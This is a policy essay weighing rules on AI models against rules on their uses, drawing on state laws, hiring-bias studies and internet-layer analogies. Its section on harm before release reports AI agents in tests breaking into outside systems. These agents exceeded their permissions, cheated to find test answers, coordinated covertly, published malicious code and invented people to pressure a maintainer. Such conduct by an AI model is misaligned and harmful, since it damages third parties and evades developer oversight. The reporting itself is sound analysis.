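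The Texas bill HB 1709 never got out of committee after businesses objected, according to Duane Morris' *Texas' New AI Law Is Now in Effect*. The state instead passed a narrower law, which took effect in January 2026 and imposes no general duty on private companies to write impact assessments.

### Colorado: a law that never took effect

Colorado enacted a law of this kind in May 2024. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained about its "complex compliance regime". A state task force then tried to improve the law. In January 2025, after months of meetings, its participants agreed only on minor changes and were still firmly divided over what should count as a "substantial factor" in a decision (Ball 2025, *The EU AI Act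 is Coming to America*).

Attempts to amend the law later that year also failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The state postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, challenged the law in court, and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, so the original law never took effect. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July still singled out the 2024 law.

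The new law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. The law drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual assessments but keeps duties to disclose information and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. People can also ask for their data, correct it and have a trained person review a decision. As of 20 November 2026, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

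The argument over "substantial factor" has continued over "materially influence". Under draft rules from October 2026, Colorado would presume that a tool influenced a decision if it produced an output about the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision was consistent with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption would cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion. The employer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer had looked at substantial other information, but would need records to prove it. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked Colorado to strengthen the rules.

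A narrower definition can make a law easier to avoid. Ball reports that New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools was so narrow that critics said employers could get around it by having someone briefly look over the software's recommendations. Any use-based rule that depends on how much a tool contributed to a decision will face a similar choice between broad and narrow definitions, because people and software often decide together.

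HB 1709 and Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, so neither state provides good evidence of what such rules cost. Ball borrows an estimate from the Centre for European Policy Studies, which expected the EU's AI Act to add about 5–15% to companies' spending on AI, and 17% at most. That estimate was for a different law and predates ChatGPT. The setbacks also don't show that rules on models are easier to pass, since California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The EU, meanwhile, has postponed its rules for high-risk applications.

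The Texas and Colorado bills show that use-based rules can cover far more companies than model-based ones, and that their boundaries can be very hard to draw. This counts against the claim that regulating use is always lighter. It counts much less against Perault, who mainly wants governments to enforce existing laws on conduct. That approach is light, largely because it requires little of companies before somebody gets hurt. Ball points out that discrimination was already illegal in both states, and the new bills added an attempt to prevent it in advance.

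### Biased hiring and unsafe medical advice

The case for regulating applications is strongest where the harm depends on how an organisation uses a model and who is affected. Hiring is a good example. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, noted in a 2024 commentary that an employer might use a general-purpose model to score applications or summarise interviewers' notes, while applicants use it to write cover letters and their former managers use it to write references. A test for bias is difficult to design without knowing which of these uses it should cover.

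Suppose an employer uses the imaginary model Larch to shortlist applicants, and tells it to prefer people without gaps in their careers. Before release, Larch's developer tested it on pairs of CVs that differed only in whether the name was a man's or a woman's, and found no difference in how it treated them. Larch shortlists 60 of the 200 men who apply (30%) but only 36 of the 200 women (18%), because more of the women have taken time off to care for children. The women's rate is 0.6 times the men's, and American employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The developer's test could not have revealed this disparity, because it came from the employer's instruction and the applicants' histories.

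Testing the model would still be useful if Larch marked down women's names wherever anyone used it, because the developer could then fix the problem for every employer at once. A set of medical questions might well also reveal if Larch gave the wrong dose of a common drug to everyone who asked. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it makes sense to study models when people rely too heavily on them for medical or legal answers.

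But those questions would not show whether a hospital's triage tool leaves out Larch's warnings, whether frightened patients forget to mention a symptom, or whether a nurse checks the ranking. Ball describes a system that some American hospitals used to recommend care. It recommended less care for Black patients because it had learned from historical data in which hospitals spent less on them. A general test of medical knowledge would not have caught this. Someone had to compare the recommendations with what the patients needed. Rejected applicants and undertreated patients may never learn that software played a part, but the employer and the hospital have records, which a regulator with authority over them can demand to see.

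## Which risks can no restriction on use catch?

Rules on use depend on a user whom a regulator can find and inspect, such as an employer, a hospital or a bank. Britain's government chose this approach in 2022, writing that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT's release a few months later strengthened worries that such rules might not be enough. A model might do damage before it has any customers, or copies of it might spread beyond anyone's control. Some users don't care about the law, and even an employer or hospital that does may be unable to detect flaws in the model it has bought.

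### Harm before any application exists

A developer may run a model for months before anyone else can use it, training it, testing it and sometimes using it for the company's own research. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests of the agents' hacking ability.

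OpenAI's case was the most serious. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test they were taking. In August, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which reports that most of the activity came from a research model the company never meant to release. OpenAI had set its agents to work separately, but they began leaving messages for one another and dividing the work. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

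Some OpenAI staff had noticed the messages in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what was going on. The agents broke into Hugging Face from about 11 July. OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack by an unknown AI system.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a model gained access to real systems without permission, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs involved three models and affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published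 a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a single hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

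A use-based rule for listed purposes such as hiring or lending would not have applied to any of this, because there was no customer and the only purpose was testing. Criminal law would also be hard to apply, because hacking offences generally require intent, and nobody at the three organisations meant to attack anyone.

One could reply that these were failures of laboratory security and so are little evidence about the models. Anthropic calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the machines connected. AISI connected its machines on purpose and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The test problems also contributed. OpenAI found that its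 models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in its test, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. Some of AISI's problems appeared to have no legitimate solution, although they did have one.

Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

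The reply is largely right about the causes, but use-based rules would still fail, because only the developer or its testers can isolate the test machines, watch what the agents do and decide when to switch the filters off. The model-based rule in the Larch example would have failed as well, because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack. Only a duty that starts during training or at first internal use would have covered that model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act, which exempts research, already imposes such a duty.

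It is harder to say how common such behaviour is. The two rates are about one in 23,500 (six runs in 141,006) and about one in 12 (ten in 122). AISI's figure comes from one exercise under unusual conditions, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unclear when the agents had good evidence that their targets were real.

Less is publicly known about internal deployment for everyday work. But the problem at OpenAI began before the hacking test, with the first unauthorised message sent on 12 May during a training run. Internal models can also be riskier than released ones in some ways, because they may be more capable, have fewer safeguards and run close to the developer's most sensitive systems.

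### Dangerous discoveries

An unreleased model can also produce information that is dangerous in itself. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies did not name the affected methods or explain how they had found the weaknesses. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They now intend to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

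Three days earlier, US security agencies had warned that AI companies' discoveries affected some cryptography currently in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards.

If a model discovers a mathematical attack, a use-based rule doesn't apply until somebody misuses the discovery. The attack may fit in a short document, and a person who gets hold of it doesn't need the model. So even a developer that never sells access to the model has the discovery to protect.

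The best objection is that the research protects people. If the flaws have always existed, a hostile government might find them too, so defenders are better off finding them first. The joint statement makes this argument and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who thinks that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Cryptographers routinely publish attacks on each other's systems. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The danger is also easy to exaggerate. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

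This is a good argument against banning the research, but not against requiring developers to report such discoveries and keep them secure. Anthropic and OpenAI say they did both voluntarily, but another developer might not.

The US government may already be doing more than asking for reports. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release. This is one journalist's account. If it is right, the United States already has a form of model-based oversight, but the government hasn't published the criteria it used, so companies cannot plan for this oversight and the public cannot check it.

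### Copies outside the developer's control

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, such as making a model resist attempts to bypass its refusals. As with Larch, publishing the weights undoes much of this work, and Ball notes that removing a model's safeguards frequently takes little computing power.

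Downloadable models are also improving. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI competes with the makers of open models, so it has some incentive to make them sound dangerous. But falling costs also support its forecast. Ball estimated in 2025 that any given ability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year.

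Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to contain and reconstruct the attack on its systems. Willison argues that the incident is the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure their software. If only a few companies and their chosen partners have the best models, everyone else must defend themselves with weaker ones. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open models, even the most advanced ones, probably outweighed the additional risk, though he expected this could change. The July incidents, more than a year later, are a reason to revisit his judgement, but they don't settle the question, because none of the models that AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI blamed was open-weight.

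Theft gives a copy of a model to someone the developer did not choose, possibly without the developer's knowledge. There is little public evidence on this. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted because of its hacking ability, through a supplier's systems. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) dates the access to a few days after the model's limited release. Using a model is different from copying its weights, and Anthropic could cut off such users once it found them. Still, the episode shows that a developer can quickly lose track of who is using even a restricted model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened control over its models' weights.

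One country's rules on models cannot stop a developer in another country from publishing a dangerous one, so they can only make such models rarer for a while. The delay may still help if defenders use the time, but researchers and small companies also lose access.

The case for preventing theft of model weights is much clearer than the case for banning their release, because theft gives the thief the model's dangerous abilities without giving the public the benefits of an open release. Requiring developers to guard their weights therefore has few of the drawbacks of banning publication. A rule that restricts only how models are used prevents neither theft nor publication.

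### People who ignore the rules

Use-based rules work best on people with something to lose. A hospital fears a fine or the loss of its licence, while somebody who plans to extort money from that hospital has already accepted the risk of prison. An additional rule about AI is unlikely to deter that person, but how much help the model gives might matter.

There is now strong evidence that models can help with hacking. OpenAI said on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The July incidents are better evidence than a company's own rating, because models broke into real organisations without a human hacker guiding them. But the companies were testing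 those models with reduced safeguards, so the incidents show what a criminal could do with an unprotected model rather than with a public chatbot.

How readily a model helps also depends on its developer. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse. So even two models from the same company can differ considerably in how hard they are for a criminal to misuse.

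There is less evidence about the effect on crime. In an August 2026 open letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies predicted that AI models would carry out a growing number of increasingly complicated cyberattacks in the coming months. They also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These companies sell the models that both sides would use, so their forecast is not independent.

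The evidence on biological weapons is weaker still. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists "meaningful uplift" towards chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the risks of recent models, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to that report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The tests did not show that the models would. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and no public test has measured how much a model would help a real attacker. The case for precaution rests mainly on the size of the possible harm.

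Some ordinary crimes could also become too numerous for the police. Ball imagines AI agents that defraud 10,000 people in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police would have to investigate each fraud, while the developer might have no duty to do anything. Ball thinks it unjust to leave the whole burden with the police and taxpayers, and wants developers to share it. He still expects prosecution to remain the main way of dealing with illegal uses of AI.

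### Why rare disasters are different

As an illustration, suppose that a million people are willing to break the rules on use, and that each has a 1% chance of stealing $1,000 by fraud this year. On average, they will commit 10,000 frauds, costing $10 million. If deterrence stops 90% of these people, the rest will commit about 1,000 frauds, costing $1 million. That is a success by most standards. Courts can compensate some of the victims, and the legislature can adjust the law next year.

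Now suppose each of the million people has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If *N* people each have an independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table applies this formula to four cases.

| Illustrative case | People | Chance for each | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrence | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% |
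| Deterrence removes 90% of people | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% |
| The same, but those who remain are five times as dangerous as average | 100,000 | 5 in 1,000,000 | 39% |
| Deterrence removes 90% of people, and safeguards in the model cut the chance for everyone else by 90% | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1% |

Deterrence works as well in the second row as it did against fraud, cutting the expected number of catastrophes by 90%, from one to 0.1. But while a country can live with the 1,000 frauds that remain, a 10% chance of a catastrophe is still terrible, and nobody can compensate the victims or learn from a series of smaller cases first. If the expected number were 0.1 every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a decade would be back to 63%.

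The third row is probably more realistic than the second. Fines and prison sentences mostly deter people who would not commit mass murder anyway, so deterring 90% of people may remove much less than 90% of the danger. In the last row, safeguards in the model reduce the danger from people the law does not deter. The effects of the two kinds of measure multiply, so a government gains by having both.

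The result depends heavily on the chance for each person, which nobody knows. If it were one in a billion, the figure in the first row would be only 0.1%, and the case for strict rules on models would be far weaker. The chances also aren't independent, because they all depend on what the same model can do. If the model can't help anyone build a weapon, having more users doesn't add to the danger. That is a good reason to test the model itself, since a single result bears on every user.

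### Defects that every application inherits

Schwab and colleagues argue that training sets a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. One of their examples is the ability to produce sexual images of children, which depends on the model's training data and safety training but may be used wherever the model is available. Training can also produce harmful behavior that the developer never intended, and this too may appear wherever the model is available.

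OpenAI found such habits when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tried to cheat by looking for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the hacking test. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI believes the messaging began when agents that had learned to work in teams carried the habit over to tasks they were meant to do alone.

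The evidence on Mythos 5 is different because it comes from two separate investigations. In Anthropic's tests the model published a malicious software package, and in AISI's it tried to get malicious code into a public project. The exercises and systems differed, which suggests that the tendency comes at least partly from the model and not just from one badly designed test. This is far from proof, since both were hacking exercises with the usual filters off, and nearly all of the incidents at AISI came from one agent's sustained activity.

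Models from the same developer can also differ in ways that a customer would struggle to discover. When signs appeared that the targets in Anthropic's tests were real, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Mythos 5 correctly considered that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned that everything was simulated after all. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

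A hospital testing a triage tool would probably miss a dangerous fault that appears once in 23,500 runs. That was the rate in Anthropic's review, but it comes from hacking tests and would not carry over directly to medicine. If the hospital ran 1,000 test cases, it would have about a 4% chance of seeing the fault. A developer can run far more tests, compare reports from many customers and examine how it trained the model.

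Defenders of use-based rules can answer that a defect harms someone only through an application, and that the previous section's arguments from context also apply to defects. The company that builds the application can add its own checks, demand documentation from the developer or choose another model. The EU's new product liability rules may let an injured person sue the developer directly. Developers also miss problems, as OpenAI did when its staff saw the first signs of trouble in May.

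These answers work quite well for frequent faults, which customers can find and liability can make developers pay for. They work less well for rare faults, because a customer can't ask about a problem it has no reason to suspect. The most useful duty would require developers to look for rare faults and tell customers what they find. OpenAI's delay also suggests that outsiders should be able to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have both turned to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the July incidents.

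### How much would rules on models add?

People who doubt the value of model-based rules often ask about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks, ordinary hacking tools and other models. In the earlier arithmetic, if each of the million people had a 0.8-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe without the model and a one-in-a-million chance with it, the model would raise the overall chance of a catastrophe from 55% to 63%. Even a perfect rule on that model could remove only those eight percentage points, and it would remove less if people could switch to another model.

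This is the right comparison for deciding what one rule on one model would achieve, but it can mislead when governments apply it to a long series of models. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the last one is already available, no single release looks like a serious problem, even though the danger may grow a great deal over ten releases. A fairer test would also compare new models with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do before any of them existed.

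Sceptics also point to safeguards outside the model, such as the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can likewise screen orders. Some outside safeguards worked in July. The software registry's security system removed the malicious package in Anthropic's incident, a human maintainer caught the bad code in AISI's, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. But the malicious package had already run on 15 systems by the time the registry removed it. AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

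The outside safeguard for cryptography is to replace the vulnerable methods, which protects people no matter who discovers the flaws. But replacing them takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish in the first half of 2027, but they are rich companies with advance knowledge of the problem. The slow spread of web encryption suggests that others may take much longer. Outside safeguards and duties on developers work better together because an early report from a developer gives everyone else more time to prepare.

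The objection that does most damage to model-based rules is that smaller models catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a standard formula for a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

Here *C* is training compute. Because the exponent is small, each further increase in compute brings a smaller improvement. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Better chips and methods multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year for both developers. On these figures, the gap in loss is widest after a little over three years. By the tenth year it is less than half as wide, even though the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much.

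Gundlach and colleagues found mixed results in real data. Among commercial models, cheap ones had come remarkably close to the best by 2025, but when the researchers compared models by size instead of price, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. They also doubt that their formula holds for newer methods, in which models learn by trial and error or from data that other models generate, because these models no longer learn only to predict a fixed body of human text.

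OpenAI's research model illustrates that doubt. OpenAI says the model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but earlier called it "even more capable". If training methods account for the difference, the leaders may have ways to stay ahead that the formula leaves out.

Ball argues that fixed thresholds can also become too broad. As costs fall, a threshold that covers only the leading firms today will cover smaller ones that may be unable to comply. Developers also update their models almost every week, so it is not always clear which version a rule applies to. Both points support Ball's case for entity-based rules.

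When smaller models catch up, it is just as bad for use-based rules, because more people whom no regulator can watch then have capable models. Duties on the leading developers would at least apply where the most dangerous abilities are likely to appear first. Ball describes these developers' models as a preview of what many more people will soon have. If smaller models are a year behind, governments and companies have about a year after the first warning to fix the weaknesses that those models could exploit.

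## How far does a general-purpose model resemble internet infrastructure?

The internet's history can guide AI regulation only as far as a general-purpose model resembles internet infrastructure. Like that infrastructure, a few models support a huge variety of products. But a model produces its own text rather than carrying what other people write, and a developer that hosts its model can see what customers ask of it. Because of these differences, the layers principle supports regulating the application for some harms and the model for others.

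### Many uses on one base

Lawrence, in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, compares language models with American telephone networks. Both are expensive to build but cheap to extend to one more customer, and as a result many businesses use the same few networks or models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, had built their business around AI from the beginning. Nearly all of these depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

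The maker of general-purpose infrastructure cannot foresee what people will do with it. For decades the Bell System, which ran most American telephone lines, barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment. In 1968 the FCC's Carterfone decision began to open the lines to that equipment. The number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and Lawrence credits the change with the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem.

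Restricting access to a model also harms users who have done nothing wrong. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool used Claude by default, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) use this case in *AI Neutrality* to argue for a version of net neutrality for models, a form of common carriage that would bar developers from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers on price, speed or quality.

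Ball draws a different lesson from much the same history. In *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he observes that American law sharply limited the liability of railroads, telephone networks, electricity companies and internet providers for their customers' misuse. He wants similar protection for AI developers that earn a safety certificate from a private body under government supervision. The two proposals are compatible, because a company that must serve everyone has a good case for not being liable for everything its customers do, though that case is strongest for a company that only carries messages.

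### Writing the message as well as carrying it

Lawrence calls telephone networks "passive pipes". A router can forward a packet without reading its contents, but a model has to process a request to answer it. Solum and Chung's fit thesis depends on the lower layers carrying data without identifying its content, so it applies less strongly to models. A developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can screen the rest. But the model often has no information about the user's purpose, as with the phishing email.

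This difference also makes a model hard to place among the internet's layers. In *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, Sabbah and Uziel (2026) adapt Benkler's scheme, putting chips and data centres in an infrastructure layer, models in the logical layer with other software and protocols, and people's use of applications in a "social" layer. The scheme helps sort laws. For example, California's law on frontier developers belongs to the logical layer, and the EU's rules on high-risk applications belong mostly to the social one. But a model in the logical layer also generates much of what people read in the social layer. Sabbah and Uziel accept that AI agents cut across their layers, and that a rule about fair outcomes may force a developer to change its training data.

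A developer that keeps the weights to itself can change or withdraw a model for everyone at once. OpenAI (2026), for example, deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Nobody could change or withdraw the email protocol or an open-weight model for everyone in this way. Published weights are more like a protocol than a hosted model is, because anyone can build on them without permission. But unlike a protocol, which only specifies how to move messages, they contain any dangerous abilities the model has learned.

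General-purpose models also differ from the internet in who owns them, which is the main reason Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, thinks AI has broken with the internet's pattern. US federal agencies defined the internet's protocols and universities built its technical foundations, so the government kept some influence over how it worked. By contrast, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024. This weakens the transparency thesis as an argument for leaving developers alone. Solum and Chung wanted to protect a network that inventors could use without anyone's permission, but Windsurf needed Anthropic's permission and lost it. Kim prefers genetically modified crops as a precedent. In the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food system and who had to show that those organisms were safe, without developing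 crops of their own.

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) objects to the comparison for nearly the opposite reason. He sees AI as part of the same system of computers, networks, data and software as the internet, not as a new technology that might resemble it. A later paper, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that they would require control over all four elements. Mueller would regulate particular applications instead. The need for such control is a serious objection to tracking every powerful chip or stopping people from sharing weights, but a much weaker one to requiring a handful of developers to test their own models, which needs no control over anyone else's computer.

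### Where five harms arise

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Applying the layers principle here means finding the layer where a harm arises, then checking whether the party at that layer has enough information to tell harmful from harmless activity.

A biased hiring tool mostly passes that test at the application. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics compared their play with that of at least 50 people already doing the job. Across all positions, its software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which is above the 0.8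 warning line used in the United States. But among individual positions with enough data, about 11% fell significantly below that line for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, so these figures are incomplete. The pymetrics models were also small and built for hiring. Still, if a specialist vendor's overall figures can hide bias in particular jobs, a general test is unlikely to reveal such bias to the developer of a general-purpose model, who is further from the employer.

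A fraud campaign arises mainly from the fraudster's intent, and an appeal for a fake charity may read exactly like one for a real charity. Fraud is therefore better addressed through criminal law and the banks that see the money move than by restricting what the model can write. A developer that hosts the model can still notice when one account asks for thousands of versions of the same suspicious letter, and close it. Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality rule would allow this, because they regard refusing criminal groups and slowing down known spammers as legitimate. But requiring developers to do this would not stop a fraudster who runs a copy of the model on their own computer.

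Someone seeking help with a biological weapon could ask a chatbot, a homework helper or a downloaded copy of the same model. The risk depends on whether the model can give useful help. The firm that made the homework helper has little reason or expertise to test for this, so the model is a better target for oversight than the application. An open-weight model has to be tested before the developer releases the weights. If the model adds little to the existing risk, the suppliers of synthetic DNA are a better target.

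When an agent causes damage during testing, there is no application to regulate, but the model is only part of the cause. Anthropic had not told its models which systems were off limits, and another company ran the test environment. AISI had set up its own tests, so a duty that bound only developers would not have covered them. AISI now requires staff to justify giving a test internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions while the test runs. The best fit is a duty on whoever runs a highly capable model with its safeguards reduced. The duty would still depend on the model's capabilities, since a weak model needs few such precautions. Even Ball, who would shield developers from liability for their customers' misuse, writes that xAI should be liable if a model escaped during the company's internal tests and began to scam people.

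The case for overseeing the model is also strong when many products share a flaw, since the developer can correct it for all of them. A customer could switch to another model, but this may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so a shared origin need not explain all of the overlap. Whatever the cause, a regulator looking for such flaws would have to compare models from several developers.

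Of the people who applied for ten positions through the hiring vendor pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions had been independent. The vendor can see this pattern, but each employer sees only its own rejections. The same tool may therefore need a check at each employer for bias in a particular job, and another at the vendor for repeated rejections across employers.

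Researchers disagree about how much harm comes from sharing a supplier. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that relying on one algorithm makes someone more likely to be shut out everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues compare real applicants screened by a shared vendor with an earlier experiment at 108 large American firms, in which repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. But that experiment used fictitious CVs designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would be rejected more often even by employers with nothing in common. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of the shared vendor.

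### Are models a chokepoint?

A well-placed duty can still achieve little if people can get around it. The four conditions from the internet cases give quite different results for hosted models, open-weight models and cloud computing.

| Condition | Hosted models | Open-weight models | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few operators? | Yes, for the leading models | No: few publishers, but anyone can run a copy | Yes, three large firms |
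| Can they tell bad from good? | Partly: they see requests, but often not the purpose | No, once the weights are public | Poorly: they know the customer and the amount of computing |
| Is it costly to avoid? | Yes for the newest abilities, no for older ones | No | Yes for training a leading model, no for running a small one |
| Do they have their own reasons to act? | Some, including lawsuits and reputation | Some before publication, few afterwards | Weak without a legal duty |

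Hosted models come closest to meeting all four. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what businesses spent on hosted access to models in 2025. But the leader can change quickly. OpenAI's share fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later, so a law that named particular companies or models would soon be out of date.

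Developers do not always have good reasons for cutting off customers. Anthropic sells a coding tool that competed with Windsurf's, and one of its founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. Banks used their power over payments against lawful businesses as well as counterfeiters, and developers could likewise deny lawful businesses access to models. If the law requires developers to cut off dangerous customers, it should probably also require them to give reasons and allow appeals, as the EU already requires of online platforms.

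Cloud computing is a good chokepoint for training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes computing power as detectable, excludable (suppliers can refuse it to someone), quantifiable and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. Cloud companies can also act more precisely than an internet provider that blocks a shared address, because they can close one customer's account. But they usually know less than the developer about what a model is doing, and the largest have invested in the developers they would be policing.

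*Beyond Training* suggests that cloud companies could identify customers and keep records when people run models, not just when they train them. This would help with large operations, such as a fraud that used thousands of agents at once, but not with a model small enough to run on a criminal's own machine. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that efficient open-weight models have already made this chokepoint partly obsolete. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) examines how the spread of AI undermines the assumption that dangerous abilities require huge amounts of computing.

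Open-weight models fail most of the conditions as soon as they are public. Lawrence finds it reassuring that the three largest American mobile carriers together answer thousands of police requests a day, which suggests that having many competitors need not prevent effective law enforcement. But carriers can answer these requests because each call passes through some company's network, and there is no equivalent company to receive a request about a private copy of a model.

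## What does the EU AI Act require of general-purpose models?

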